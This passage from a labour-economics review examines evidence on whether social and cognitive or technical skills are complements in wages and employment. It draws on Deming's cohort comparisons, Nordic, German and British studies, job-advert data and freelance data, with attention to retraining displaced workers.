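Deming also checked whether the interaction could be a measurement artefact. If the AFQT and the social score were both imprecise measures of one general ability, multiplying them could produce a positive coefficient even if the two skills did not reinforce each other. The same should then happen with his noncognitive score. But the interaction between cognitive and noncognitive skill is 0.008, which is not statistically significant, and it drops to 0.001 with education controlled. He concludes that only cognitive and social skill are complements. The evidence favours his conclusion, but in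 the regression that includes both interactions, the social one is 0.017 and each has a standard error of 0.006, so the two are too close for the test to be conclusive.

Deming also uses regressions to track the same workers' pay as they change occupations. For a worker with average skills, moving to an occupation 10 percentiles higher in social skill intensity goes with a pay rise of about 0.4 percent. For a worker whose social skills are one standard deviation higher, the rise is about 0.9 percent. These figures come from the table in Deming's article. The text gives them as 3.9 and 8.9 percent, but the table is almost certainly right, since Deming interprets a later table on the same scale correctly. The difference matters for retraining because an average worker who moved up 30 percentiles, a big change of occupation, would gain about 1.2 percent by the table and nearly 12 percent by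 the text.

In these regressions, cognitive skill raises the gain from moving into a more social occupation by more than social skill does. For each 10-percentile increase in an occupation's social demands, one standard deviation of cognitive skill adds 1.1 percentage points to the gain, compared with 0.5 for social skill. So a worker's cognitive skill and a job's social demands seem to reinforce each other. But workers who score high on both cognitive and social skill get no clear extra gain beyond these two effects when they move into a more social occupation.

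### Comparing the 1979 and 1997 cohorts

To find out whether returns had changed, Deming added a second survey, which followed Americans who were 12 to 16 in 1997. He compared the cohorts at ages 25 to 33, using data from the late 1980s and early 1990s for the older cohort and from 2004 to 2012 for the younger one. The table gives his estimates for the log hourly pay of full-time workers, with standard errors in brackets.

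| | 1979 cohort | Change | 1997 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skill | 0.203 | −0.052 (0.008) | 0.151 |
| Social skill | 0.020 | +0.017 (0.008) | 0.037 |
| Interaction | 0.006 | −0.004 (0.008) | 0.002 |

The return to social skill rose between the two cohorts, and the return to cognitive skill fell. There is no evidence that complementarity grew. The interaction between the two skills was close to zero in both cohorts, and its estimated change is slightly negative. Given the standard error, the true change could be anywhere from about −0.020 to +0.012, so some growth is possible.

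The estimates in Deming's 2017 article do not support the claim that skill complementarity has grown, although that claim often appears in summaries of this research. For example, the National Bureau of Economic Research wrote in its digest of Deming's 2015 working paper that complementarity "has grown over time," though that draft may have differed from the article. The mistake is easy to make because the article finds complementarity in one set of regressions and a rising return to social skill in another, and cites with approval Weinberger's claim that complementarity has grown.

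Deming acknowledges in a footnote that the cohort comparison shows little complementarity, and gives two reasons. The comparison covers only younger workers, and restricting his main regression to the same ages shrinks the interaction by about 30 percent. It also leaves out school clubs and sports, because the 1997 survey did not ask about them, and dropping those items shrinks the interaction by about 50 percent. Together the two changes would reduce the interaction from 0.019 to about 0.007, close to the 0.006 in the table. These reasons explain why the interaction is small in the older cohort, but they don't suggest that a better measure would show growth.

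The stronger interaction among older workers might mean that complementarity increases with experience, or that it increased over time for everyone. Data from the 1979 cohort alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its members were older in later years. Deming makes the same point about the gains from moving into social occupations, which were also larger for older workers.

Those gains rose sharply between the cohorts. Moving to a job 10 percentiles higher in social skill intensity brought young workers no gain in the 1979 cohort and a gain of about 2.1 percent in the 1997 cohort, while the gain from moving into more mathematical work roughly halved. The rise was greater for people with high AFQT scores, which is the closest the article comes to showing growing complementarity. But this difference shrinks by more than half, and is no longer statistically significant,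 when Deming also lets the gain from mathematical work vary with a worker's skills. Jobs that need social skill often need mathematics too, so the effects of the two cannot be cleanly separated in these data.

#### Full-time work

Displaced workers lose more than pay, and the results for employment are quite different from those for pay. One standard deviation more social skill went with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of working full-time in the 1979 cohort and a 3.0 point higher chance in the 1997 cohort. For employment, the interaction between social and cognitive skill is negative. In the 1997 cohort, the same increase in social skill went with a chance about 4.3 points higher for someone one standard deviation below the cognitive average, but only 1.7 points higher for someone one standard deviation above it.

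Social skill seems to help people get or keep full-time work most when their cognitive skill is low, which is the opposite of complementarity. This may be partly because about 85 percent of the sample already worked full-time, and high scorers had less room to improve. Even so, a training agency that offered communication courses only to people with strong test scores, because it believed the skills were complements, could be turning away those with the most to gain.

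The employment results also make the wage results harder to interpret. If social skill increasingly determines who works full-time, the full-time workers in the two cohorts were selected differently, and Deming advises caution in comparing their pay. He thinks the comparison probably understates the rise in the return to social skill.

#### Falling returns to cognitive skill

Castex and Dechter reported in 2014 that cognitive test scores earned a smaller return in the 2000s than in the 1980s, and Deming's estimates show the same decline. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, reanalysed Deming's two surveys for men aged 23 to 33 and found that the cognitive return fell from 15.4 to 8.6 percent per standard deviation, while the social return rose from 1.8 to 4.4 percent, mostly among the college-educated. They suggest that slower technological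 progress in the 2000s reduced demand for cognitive work.

Weinberger found the opposite trend for mathematics, but the periods differ. Her later cohort's pay is from 1999, and Deming's later cohort enters his comparison in 2004. The two studies could both be right if the return to cognitive skill rose until about the end of the century and then fell, and if complementarity grew in the 1980s and 1990s and levelled off before Deming's later cohort started work. But they also use different tests, social measures and samples, any of which might explain the disagreement.

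Kim and Kwon strengthen the case that the return to social skills rose, because the result holds under different choices about whom to include and what to control for. However, they used the same respondents as Deming, so theirs is not an independent replication. Their main equation allows the return to each skill to change between cohorts, but not the interaction between the skills, so it cannot show whether complementarity grew. Their data end in 2013 and, like Deming's, cover a labour market without generative AI.

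### How much the social measures can bear

Deming's cohort comparison relies entirely on how people rated their own temperament. Neither survey used a psychological test of social skill. For the older cohort, the comparison uses only the two questions about how outgoing people were, answered on a four-point scale. The later survey asked people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that they were "extraverted or enthusiastic" and "reserved or quiet."

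The change of questions could also create a trend by itself. Random error in a score weakens its link with pay, so if the later questions measured sociability more accurately, the estimated return would rise even if employers had changed nothing. The coefficient rose from 0.020 to 0.037. For better measurement alone to produce that rise, the share of the score's variation that reflects real sociability would need to be more than three times as high in the later survey, for example 75 percent instead of 22. That seems unlikely, but a smaller improvement could explain part of the rise.

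The older survey added the two personality items in 2014, so both cohorts can be compared on the same questions. Kim and Kwon use those answers to build an alternative score, which removes the difference in wording. But by 2014 the respondents were about 50 or older, and years in a job that involved dealing with people may have made some of them more outgoing. The alternative score could then partly be a result of their careers.

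School activities have the advantage of predating work. They also seem to matter for the central finding, since about half of Deming's interaction disappears without them. Perhaps belonging to a team or club shows an ability to work with others that measures of shyness miss. In that case the full score, which includes activities, is the better measure and complementarity is real. But joining in may also reflect ambition, health or a well-funded school, and these could help able students more than others. Weinberger attributes the pay advantage of school athletes and leaders partly to what they learned and partly to the kind of people who took part. Her results changed little when she compared students within the same school, which counts against school quality as the explanation but does not rule out ambition or health.

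Her measure is also very broad. Playing any sport, including casual games within the school, is enough to count as having high social skill, so nearly two-thirds of the men in each cohort qualify. The group probably mixes people who were good with others and people who just liked sport. That kind of error tends to hide complementarity, so the weak results in these studies do not rule out that the skills employers care about have a larger effect.

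## Which workers receive the social skill premium

Deming's estimate of a rising return to social skill is an average over young Americans, but many of the people who lose their jobs to automation did routine work and never went to college. Findings from five countries conflict on whether such workers have shared in the gains. In the United States the return rose mainly for college-educated men, while in Finland it rose most for men on low pay. None of the studies found growing complementarity between social and cognitive skill, though only three reported testing for it.

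Kim and Kwon divide Deming's two surveys by education. *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022) matches Swedish men's pay to the ratings psychologists gave them as conscripts. An earlier version, *The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (2018), breaks the results down in more detail. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) links earnings in Finland to a personality test that the army gives its recruits. Navarini compares two cohorts of young Germans, and *Social skills and the individual wage growth of less educated workers* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024) follows British workers with few qualifications.

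| Country | Years | Measure of social skill | Who gained most | Did the interaction with cognitive skill grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Kim and Kwon) | 1982–98 and 2003–13 | Self-rated sociability | College-educated men | Not reported |
| Sweden (Edin and colleagues) | 1992–2013 | Psychologist's rating at 18 or 19 | Men on high pay | No; positive throughout |
| Finland (Izadi and Tuhkuri) | 2001–15 | Extraversion score at about 20 | Men on low pay or out of work | No; near zero for extraversion |
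| Germany (Navarini) | Born 1987–95 and 1996–2003 | Questionnaire at 17 | Similar gains at high and low test scores | No; near zero |
| Britain (Aghion and colleagues) | 2003–18 | Social demands of the occupation | Less-educated workers who stayed with an employer (the only group studied) | Not tested |

### Education

Among American men with a high school education, one standard deviation more social skill was associated with 2.6 percent higher pay in the older cohort and 2.4 percent in the younger one. Among college-educated men, the figure rose from 1.2 to 7.5 percent. The estimated change for high school-educated men is imprecise, and the true change could have been a rise of about 2.5 percentage points. But the difference between the two groups' trends is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

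The makeup of the college group is less clear. Kim and Kwon define it as men with at least a bachelor's degree, who make up 22 to 26 percent of the sample in their summary statistics. But about 41 percent of the observations in this regression are in the college group, so it probably includes men without a degree. The true difference between graduates and everyone else could be larger or smaller than the one they report.

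If the contrast is real, social skill and a college education have become complements, much as Weinberger found for school sports and leadership. Little follows from this about whether social and cognitive skill are complements, because Kim and Kwon do not report the interaction between them.

High-school-educated men moved into more social work, but mostly into jobs that need little mathematics. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of them in such jobs rose from 8.0 to 10.3 percent, while the share in jobs that need both mathematics and social skill stayed at about 21.5 percent. Among college-educated men, the share in jobs that need both rose from 39 to 47 percent. When two jobs had the same mathematical demands, the one ranked 10 percentiles higher in social demands paid high-school-educated men about 0.5 percent less, but it paid college-educated men in the younger cohort about 2 percent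 more. However, Kim and Kwon's equation assumes that this pay difference was the same in both cohorts for high-school-educated men, so it would not detect any recent improvement.

The Finnish results show the opposite. Izadi and Tuhkuri sorted men aged 36 to 39 into thirds by cognitive score and by extraversion, and compared average earnings in 2001 with those of men the same age in 2015. For men with low cognitive scores, earnings grew by 33 percent if they were highly extraverted and by 19 percent if they were not. For men with high cognitive scores, extraversion made almost no difference, with earnings growing by 22 percent among extraverts and 23 percent among introverts. Dividing the men by college education instead of test scores gave similar results.

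In Britain, Aghion and colleagues studied 39,442 people aged 19 to 39 with at most the equivalent of a high school education. They had no measure of each person's social skill, so they rated occupations using O*NET items on teamwork, coordination, listening and responsibility for other people's results. In the third of occupations rated most social, pay grew by an extra 0.4 to 0.5 percent for each year with the same employer.

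This advantage tapers off, and the estimates imply that it is about 3 percent after ten years, or roughly 32p an hour at the sample's average wage of £10.43. A displaced worker would lose it and start again. Because the gain is over a worker's time in a job, it does not show that the return to social skill has risen over the decades.

Workers also left the more social jobs sooner. Aghion and colleagues take this as a sign that employers only gradually find out who has social skill, and that those who turn out to lack it leave. On this reading, the workers who stay long enough to earn the extra pay are those whose employers have found them to have social skill. The latest version, *Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026), reports this wage growth for "a significant fraction" of less-educated workers, not all of them.

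They also found higher returns in firms with more educated staff. This fits Deming's theory of task trading, but it concerns how colleagues' skills complement each other. It doesn't show that one person with both social and cognitive skills earns a premium for the combination.

The British and American results may conflict less than they seem to. The men in Kim and Kwon's sample were aged 23 to 33, so few of them can have spent ten years with one employer. A benefit that grows by less than half a percent a year would barely show up in their estimates.

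### Pay and employment

The sharpest disagreement is between the Swedish and Finnish studies, which is surprising because the two countries have similar labour markets and both studies use military records on most men in each cohort. In the Swedish private sector, the return to one standard deviation of the psychologist's rating rose from about 7 percent in 1992 to about 14 percent in 2013. Edin and colleagues found that the increase was greatest in the top tenth of the wage distribution. They estimate that this increase explains 60 percent of the growth in the gap between high and middling pay from 1995 to 2010, but 25 percent of the growth in the gap between middling and low pay.

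About half of the Swedish increase between 1995 and 2010, 2.7 of 5.2 points, came from differences between occupations, as highly rated men increasingly worked in the better-paid ones. The other 2.5 points came from within occupations. The return to the rating relative to the return to cognitive skill also grew more slowly in routine occupations than in others. A displaced worker would therefore have had to move into a different occupation to share fully in the gains, and social skill alone may not be enough to make that move.

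In Finland, the return to extraversion rose from about 1 percent to 6 percent at the 20th percentile of earnings, but only from about 3 percent to 5 percent at the median. Much of the change was in men's chances of having work. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion were 0.5 percentage points more likely to be in steady employment in 2001 and 2.5 points more likely in 2015. Among men in steady work, the return rose only modestly.

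The studies measure different outcomes, which may explain part of the conflict between them but not all of it. The main Swedish figures are for monthly pay, adjusted to full-time hours, so months without work don't lower them. The Finnish figures are for annual earnings, which fall when someone is unemployed for part of the year. But Edin and colleagues also looked at annual earnings and found much the same trend as for monthly pay. They found that highly rated men were more likely to have a job, but that this advantage did not grow over the two decades.

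Timing probably matters more. Most of the Swedish increase came in the second half of the 1990s, before the Finnish data begin. Izadi and Tuhkuri point out that the Swedish increase after 2001 also came from the lower part of the wage distribution. Perhaps employers first paid more for social skill in senior jobs and only later began to look for it in ordinary ones. If so, a study that ends in the 1990s and one that starts in 2001 would get different results about who gains, even within one country.

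The two armies also measured different things. The Swedish rating mixes social skill with persistence and emotional stability. The Finnish test has 218 yes-or-no statements, from which Izadi and Tuhkuri could measure extraversion, which they define as sociability plus energy, separately from conscientiousness. The return to extraversion tripled from about 2.5 to 7.5 percent, while the return to conscientiousness stayed at around 5 percent. This makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that social skill also drove the Swedish trend. Part of the Finnish increase may be a return to energy, which is not a social skill.

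The American evidence is also closer to the Finnish when we look at employment. In Deming's younger cohort, social skill raised the chance of full-time work most for people with low cognitive scores, although the growth in hourly pay went mainly to the college-educated. Kim and Kwon confirm that social skill became more important for full-time work among men, but they did not break that result down by education. Less-educated Americans may have gained from social skill mostly by getting and keeping jobs, which a study of hourly wages would not measure.

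Union agreements could have the same effect. They keep up wages for the lowest-paid workers in both Nordic countries, so an employer who values a sociable applicant may hire him rather than offer him more money. That would fit the Finnish results, but Sweden has such agreements too, and the link between sociability and employment did not strengthen there.

The Finnish study is the most encouraging for displaced workers, who first need a job. Extraverted men there had left school earlier, spent more years in work and been unemployed less often. They did not end up in especially well-paid occupations, though they became managers more often. In *A study*, a press release from the VATT Institute for Economic Research, Izadi suggests that new service jobs and a greater need for teamwork might explain the trend, but calls the root cause an open question. The army tested these men at about age 20,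 so the results concern people who were already outgoing as young adults. An adult who becomes a little more confident on a course may not get the same benefit.

### Social skill, diligence and test scores

In Sweden, the interaction between cognitive skill and the psychologist's rating was positive in every year, so the two were complements, in percentage terms, among men of about 40. The interaction was about as large in 2010 as in 1995, even though the return to the rating itself had risen steeply. In Finland, the interaction between cognitive skill and an average of seven personality traits fell from about 5 to 2.5 percent. The interaction between cognitive skill and extraversion alone was close to zero throughout.

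Navarini finds a similar result for Germany with a more elaborate method. He uses each person's record from primary school onwards, including the teacher's recommendation for a secondary school track, to infer which of two hidden types the person probably belongs to. These types are meant to allow for ability that the tests miss. He then simulates how one standard deviation more of a skill would change pay in the first job. The table shows the direct returns, which hold later education fixed. Low and high scorers are one standard deviation below and above the cognitive average.

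| One standard deviation more of | Cognitive score | Born 1987–95 | Born 1996–2003 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social skill | Low | 2.6% | 8.6% | +6.0 |
| Social skill | High | 1.9% | 8.9% | +7.1 |
| Diligence | Low | 6.2% | −3.5% | −9.8 |
| Diligence | High | 0.2% | 6.9% | +6.7 |

The value of social skill rose nearly as much for people with low cognitive scores as for those with high scores. In Navarini's main estimates, the interaction between the two skills was close to zero in both cohorts and changed by only half a percentage point. He suggests that stronger complementarity between the skills explains the rise, because a more flexible version of his model shows the largest gains among people who are above average in both, but his main estimates do not support this explanation.

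Diligence did become more complementary with cognitive skill. In the older cohort, the labour market rewarded people with low test scores for being careful and efficient, but in the younger cohort it no longer did. Navarini found that diligent people tend to enter occupations with many routine tasks, and that these occupations have shrunk in Germany. His explanation is that conscientious workers with weak academic skills used to do well in such jobs and now have fewer of them to go into. Of all the groups in these studies, these workers most closely resemble the typical displaced worker. For them, the higher return to social skill may only offset the lost return to diligence.

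These estimates are less certain than they look. Navarini gives the average rise in the direct return to social skill as 6.5 points, with a standard error of 1.4. But the standard errors for the two cohorts are 1.8 and 2.7 points, so if the cohorts are independent samples, the standard error of the difference should be about 3.2, and the rise would be only about twice that. In his simpler regression with controls for education, the rise is 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. The fall in the return to diligence among low scorers is somewhat more certain, at about two and a half times its standard error, calculated in the same way.

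These findings all concern first jobs. The youngest Germans in the data had barely reached working age, so those with a recorded wage had mostly left education early. Navarini tries to correct for this in his model, but everyone in his sample is much younger and less experienced than a 50-year-old machinist.

### Women

The American, Swedish and Finnish studies cover only men. Two of them rely on data from conscription, and Kim and Kwon left women out because their labour market participation changed so much over the period. According to the Finnish press release, the results may not apply to women. Navarini includes both sexes but combines them in his main estimates.

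Evidence on women comes mostly from the occupations they work in. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2023) found that since 1980 social tasks have become more important in higher-paying American occupations than in lower-paying ones. They calculate that this accounts for an important part of women's movement into well-paid work relative to men's. In an earlier paper, *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women*, they reported that college-educated women became more likely to work in high-wage cognitive occupations, even though their numbers grew much faster than those of college-educated men. Normally, such an increase in supply would make good jobs harder to get, so they infer that employers wanted more of something women were more likely to offer.

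Their argument depends on women having a comparative advantage in social tasks, but less discrimination and changes in what women studied could also have moved them into the same occupations. The results concern demand for social skill, and do not test whether having both social and cognitive skill raises a woman's pay by more than the sum of what each would add separately. Even if social skill is the right explanation, the gains went to women in well-paid occupations, many of them graduates, so the results are a poor guide to the prospects of a woman without a degree who loses a clerical job.

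British data provide slightly more evidence on less-educated women. Aghion and colleagues show that average pay rises more with age in the most social occupations than in the least social ones, for both women and men. These are raw averages, so part of the difference may reflect who enters and stays in each kind of job.

### Care work

Care assistants are badly paid, although their work requires patience, tact and an ability to notice what other people are feeling. Pay must therefore depend on more than a job's social demands. The British figures for less-educated workers show a similar mismatch between social demands and pay.

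| Social demands of the occupation | Share of women | Average hourly pay | Share working full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 45% | £8.86 | 71% |
| Middle third | 57% | £9.31 | 66% |
| Highest third | 34% | £13.30 | 90% |

Women are the majority in the middle third, but moving there from the lowest third raises pay by only 45p an hour. Almost all of the pay difference is between the middle and top thirds. One reason is probably that Aghion and colleagues' index for rating occupations includes leading other people, being responsible for their results and making decisions that affect the company. A supervisor scores highly on all of these, but a care assistant who spends the whole day with patients may not.

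Workers in the top third of occupations also had more qualifications, longer tenure and more cognitively demanding jobs. Controlling for such differences reduces their pay advantage over workers in all other occupations from about 14 to 8 percent.

Deming's theory of task trading may also help explain low pay in care. A home carer mostly works alone with a client. Her social skill makes the care better, but it does not let her trade tasks with an engineer or a surgeon, and she can only look after one person at a time. A nurse who coordinates a hospital ward can use her social skill to trade tasks with colleagues, even if she is no better with people than the carer.

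Care wages also depend on the supply of workers. Many people can start care work without long training, and some like it enough to accept less money, as Krueger and Schkade suggested of gregarious workers in general. Governments pay for much of the care in Britain and the United States, so public budgets limit wages even when employers are short of staff.

Retraining displaced workers for care jobs therefore has mixed results for them. The jobs are hard to automate, and someone who is good with people may find one quickly. But a machinist who earned a skilled wage could take a large pay cut, and better communication skills would do little to close the gap unless the new job also led to a supervisory role or a nursing qualification.

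## Whether the result extends from test scores to technical skills

The wage studies covered so far mostly pair social skill with test scores, but retraining courses teach technical skills such as bookkeeping, welding or programming. A premium for combining social skill with a high test score may not apply to these skills. Evidence closer to technical skill comes from trends in employment and pay across occupations, from job adverts and from a freelancing website. Employment has grown in jobs that need both social and technical skills, and these jobs tend to pay well. But nobody has yet used these data to show that workers with a technical skill gain more from learning a social one than other workers do.

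### Growth in jobs that need both

Deming sorted American occupations into four groups by whether they rank above or below the median in social demands and in mathematical demands. He measured mathematical demands with three O*NET items: whether a job requires mathematical reasoning, whether workers use mathematics to solve problems, and how much mathematics they need to know. Weinberger did something similar for young men, using an older government guide called the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The table shows how each group's share of employment changed, in percentage points.

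| What the occupation demands | All workers, 1980–2012 (Deming) | Men aged 25–30, 1980–2000 (Weinberger) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and social skill | +7.2 | +2.5 |
| Social skill only | +4.6 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics only | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| Neither | −8.5 | −2.0 |

Jobs that need both social and mathematical skills grew most in each study. In Deming's figures, jobs with high social and low mathematical demands also grew strongly, which suggests that demand for social skill is rising with or without mathematics. Weinberger found no such growth, perhaps because her measure of social demands is narrower. It covers responsibility for directing, controlling and planning, so it puts supervisors in the social-only group and managers, physicians and scientists in the group that needs both. Some of the growth she found in jobs that need both may be growth in management.

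Pay followed a similar pattern. Deming found that inflation-adjusted median hourly pay rose by about 26 percent between 1980 and 2012 in jobs that need both mathematics and social skills, and by only 5.9 percent in jobs that need mathematics but little social skill. The slow growth in the second group helps to rule out a shortage of technical workers as the reason those jobs shrank, because employers struggling to fill them would probably have raised pay by more than 0.2 percent a year.

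Weinberger found that in 1979, young men in jobs that needed both skills earned about as much as those in jobs that needed one, but by 1999, young men in jobs that needed both earned more. The premium for jobs needing both grew fastest among men aged 31 to 60 and lasted into the recession at the end of the 2000s.

The trend is fairly robust. Deming finds the same basic pattern of employment with cutoffs other than the median, and social jobs still grew strongly when he left out all managerial, health care and education occupations. He concludes that offshoring, trade and the shift towards services explain some but not all of the change. The weaker point for retraining is that he uses mathematics to represent technical skill. A plumber or machine repairer has a great deal of technical skill but may need little mathematics, and would then be counted as having only social skill or neither skill.

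### Technology jobs since 2012

Technical employment has recovered since Deming's data end. He found that the share of employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) rose by 1.33 percentage points between 1980 and 2000, then fell by 0.12 points by 2012. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) report in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that the STEM share has risen by more than 50 percent since 2010, driven by software and other computer jobs. Anyone who avoided technical work because of the earlier figures would have missed this growth.

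The boom in software jobs does not show whether the combination of social and technical skills became more valuable, because the total includes both jobs with constant contact with clients and colleagues and jobs with very little, and does not reveal which kind grew faster.

Jobs that involve dealing with people did not always grow either. Deming and colleagues found that employment in retail sales fell by 25 percent in a decade, probably because of online shopping, and that growth in low-paid service jobs stalled. A displaced worker who retrained as a sales assistant because computers are bad at social interaction would have entered a shrinking occupation.

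### Why growing occupations do not prove a return to the second skill

Suppose a town's factories pay technicians $30 an hour and engineering managers $50. Over ten years, the factories hire more managers and raise their pay to $55. Official statistics would show rising employment and pay in jobs that need both technical and social skill. But a technician who takes a negotiation course and stays in her job still earns $30. She earns $55 only if the course helps her become a manager, which may also take a degree and years of experience.

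Weinberger's data suggest that a college degree matters a lot. She looked at men from the high school class of 1972 who were working full-time in 1986. Of those with above-average mathematics scores who had also played sports or led an activity, 45 percent were in occupations that need both kinds of skill, compared with 17 percent of those with neither advantage. With the other factors held equal, sports or leadership raised the chance of being in such an occupation by about 4 percentage points, a high mathematics score by about 11 points and a college degree by about 26 points. A six-month course in communication is unlikely to have as large an effect as a degree.

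Deming comes closest to testing whether technical work makes social skill more valuable to the individual. He followed the same workers from one occupation to another to check whether skills paid more in jobs with heavier mathematical demands, and found no statistically significant difference. This supports his argument, because it suggests that the higher return to social skill in social occupations is not just a return to doing complex work. It also counts against extending his result to technical skill. But he mentions the finding only in passing and gives no estimate or standard error, so we can't tell whether the true effect is close to zero or the data are too noisy to reveal it.

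### Adverts that list both skills

O*NET gives every programmer's job the same rating, but employers ask for different skills when they advertise for programmers. *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets* (Deming and Kahn, 2018) studied nearly 45 million American adverts for professional jobs from 2010 to 2015. It counted an advert as requiring cognitive skill if it contained a term such as "problem solving", "research" or "statistics", and social skill if it contained one such as "communication" or "negotiation". About 37 percent of adverts required cognitive skill, 36 percent required social skill and about a quarter required both.

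Only 13 percent of the adverts gave a wage, so Deming and Kahn used official figures for average pay in each occupation and metropolitan area. Programmers in Washington, DC, for example, earned about 25 percent more than programmers in Manchester-Nashua, New Hampshire. Employers asked for social skills in 35 percent of the Washington adverts and 21 percent of the New Hampshire ones. Deming and Kahn suspect that the Washington programmers did more complex work, perhaps planning with clients or overseeing colleagues. But Washington is a more expensive city with more educated workers, so they added controls for these differences in stages.

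The table applies their estimates to a hypothetical change in which 10 percent of the adverts for an occupation in one area switch from listing neither skill to listing cognitive skill, social skill or both. It shows the associated difference in average pay. All three estimates control for the education, experience and other skills that employers asked for.

| Additional controls | Cognitive only | Social only | Both |
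|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0% | −0.9% | +8.5% |
| Broad occupation, industry and features of the area | +1.8% | +2.4% | +5.9% |
| Exact occupation, industry and area | +0.5% | +0.2% | +1.4% |

In the last row, the figure for both skills is about twice the sum of the other two. The estimated interaction is nearly four times its standard error, which is real evidence of complementarity in percentage terms. The complementarity is far smaller than the first row suggests, because most of the raw association comes from differences between occupations and places. Deming and Kahn averaged the data over the six years, so they cannot tell whether the complementarity was growing.

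Their measure of cognitive skill still mostly captures general reasoning. They used the software and finance categories only as controls, and didn't publish the coefficients or test how these skills combine with social skill. The same adverts could probably show whether employers pay extra for programmers who work well in teams, which would be a much better guide for retraining.

Deming and Kahn report that firms which often ask for specialised software also tend to ask for project management (a correlation of 0.50) and, to a lesser extent, social skills (0.25). These firms are less likely than others to ask for customer service (−0.33). A displaced worker who took courses in programming and customer service might learn two skills that few employers want in the same person.

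Adverts also record only what employers ask for, and the person hired may lack several of those skills. Employers can easily add "communication" to an advert, and they may leave out skills that seem obvious. Deming and Kahn give the example of social skill in sales jobs. Their wage figures also cover everyone in an occupation, including people hired years earlier, when employers may have wanted different skills.

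### Pay offers for new skills

More employers now state pay in their adverts, partly because some American states require it. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, used 53 million adverts from 2020 to 2024 to estimate how much more employers offer for newly requested skills. They define a skill as new if less than 1 percent of the adverts that listed it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in the first two years of that period. TikTok and the data software Power BI qualify, but Microsoft Office does not. They control for the number of skills in each advert, so the premium does not just reflect a longer list.

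Among adverts from the same firm and year, for the same occupation, industry and county, those with at least one new skill offered wages about 2.4 percent higher, or 73 cents an hour more at the sample's average wage of $30.68. The premium depends heavily on the kind of skill. Both columns below compare adverts from the same firm and year, and the second compares only those for the same occupation, industry and county.

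| Kind of new skill | Extra pay offered | Extra pay, stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Analytical | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Routine manual | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Routine cognitive | −0.5% | 1.7% |
| Interpersonal | 1.4% | 0.5% |

These figures are a poor test of social skill, although they seem to favour technical courses over social ones. Employers were already asking for teamwork and negotiation in 2010, so neither counts as new, and the interpersonal row leaves out most of what other studies mean by social skill. Koll and colleagues also do not report whether employers offer more for a new technical skill when they ask for social skill too, so their results have little bearing on complementarity. The results are more useful to a former machinist deciding which technical course to take, since new manual skills brought roughly as much extra pay as new analytical ones.

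The premium for a technical skill may fade as more people learn it. When Koll and colleagues used definitions that gave more weight to newer skills, the estimated premium was, if anything, larger, which they suggest is because these skills are scarcer. Scarcity might also explain why job adverts offered about 9 percent more for skills in building AI tools but only about 4 percent more for skills in using them. If an agency takes two years to set up a course, much of the premium could be gone by the time the first students graduate. Social skill may hold its value for longer, but comparing opening offers cannot show this.

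Advertised pay can also differ from actual wages because applicants negotiate, although Koll and colleagues cite research showing that it closely tracks the average pay of new hires. Many adverts give only a range, and among those with an exact figure the premium falls from 2.4 to 1.4 percent. A firm may also mention new software mainly when it wants someone more senior, even within the same official occupation. Vacancies that never appear online are often in small firms and union hiring halls, where a displaced industrial worker might well look for work.

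### Combining skills in freelance work

Freelancing websites record the pay for completed work. In *What is the Price of a Skill?*, Stephany and Teutloff (2022) analysed 49,884 projects by American freelancers on one such site between 2014 and 2022. For each of 962 skills, they compared the hourly rate on projects that required it with the rate on other projects, allowing for the year, the type of work and the freelancer's experience. They then examined why some skills had higher premiums than others.

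A skill tended to be worth more if freelancers used it with a wide range of other skills, especially if those skills were valuable themselves. A skill's premium was about 7.6 percentage points higher when the three skills most closely linked to it had premiums 10 points higher. Stephany and Teutloff call this complementarity, but the pattern does not require one skill to make another more productive.

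Suppose that programming adds 20 percent to the rate for any project and that formatting spreadsheets adds nothing. If half of the projects that involve formatting also involve programming, and few other projects do, formatting will appear to have a premium of nearly 10 percent. This premium comes from programming, because each of the 962 comparisons measures one skill without adjusting for the others. Stephany and Teutloff excluded shared projects when they calculated the value of a skill's neighbours, but that does not solve the problem. Programming would still look valuable in the remaining projects, and so would formatting, because it often appears alongside programming.

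Another of their findings is closer to the complementarity that an interaction coefficient measures. Most skills were worth more when freelancers combined them with skills from a different broad group, such as design, marketing or software. The same course could therefore raise one worker's pay more than another's. The Oxford Internet Institute, in *The value of AI skills*, uses the research to argue for training tailored to each worker, ideally within firms. That seems sensible, but the freelancers chose which skills to combine, and those who can work across several fields may be more capable in ways the site does not record.

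These freelancers completed their projects alone, so a premium for combining skills cannot come from trading tasks with colleagues, as in Deming's theory. It fits better with Weinberger's argument that hiring one person with two skills avoids having to coordinate two people. But the site does not measure social skill, and Stephany and Teutloff accept that social skill may play a different role in ordinary jobs. They cite a study of 31 countries by Grundke and colleagues, who found that digital-intensive industries favour workers who combine advanced numeracy with communication and management skills. Numeracy, again, is closer to general ability than to what technical courses teach.

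The freelance data mostly show the value of combining technical skills with each other. For a displaced bookkeeper choosing a second skill, the data support learning data analysis more directly than learning negotiation.

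## How generative AI changes the value of social and technical skills

In explaining the rising return to social skill, Deming assumes that computers take over work with explicit rules and leave conversation to people. Generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request, does not fit this assumption because it can both write a program and argue a case. It could therefore raise or lower the return to social skill, and it may not change the complementarity between social and technical skills in the same direction.

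Generative AI might do technical tasks and leave people with more social work, or it might do the social tasks itself. It might also make it easier to work with colleagues or to manage without them. Some evidence supports each possibility, but it comes mostly from job adverts and experiments, which don't show how much social skills add to a worker's pay.

### What the task-trading model predicts

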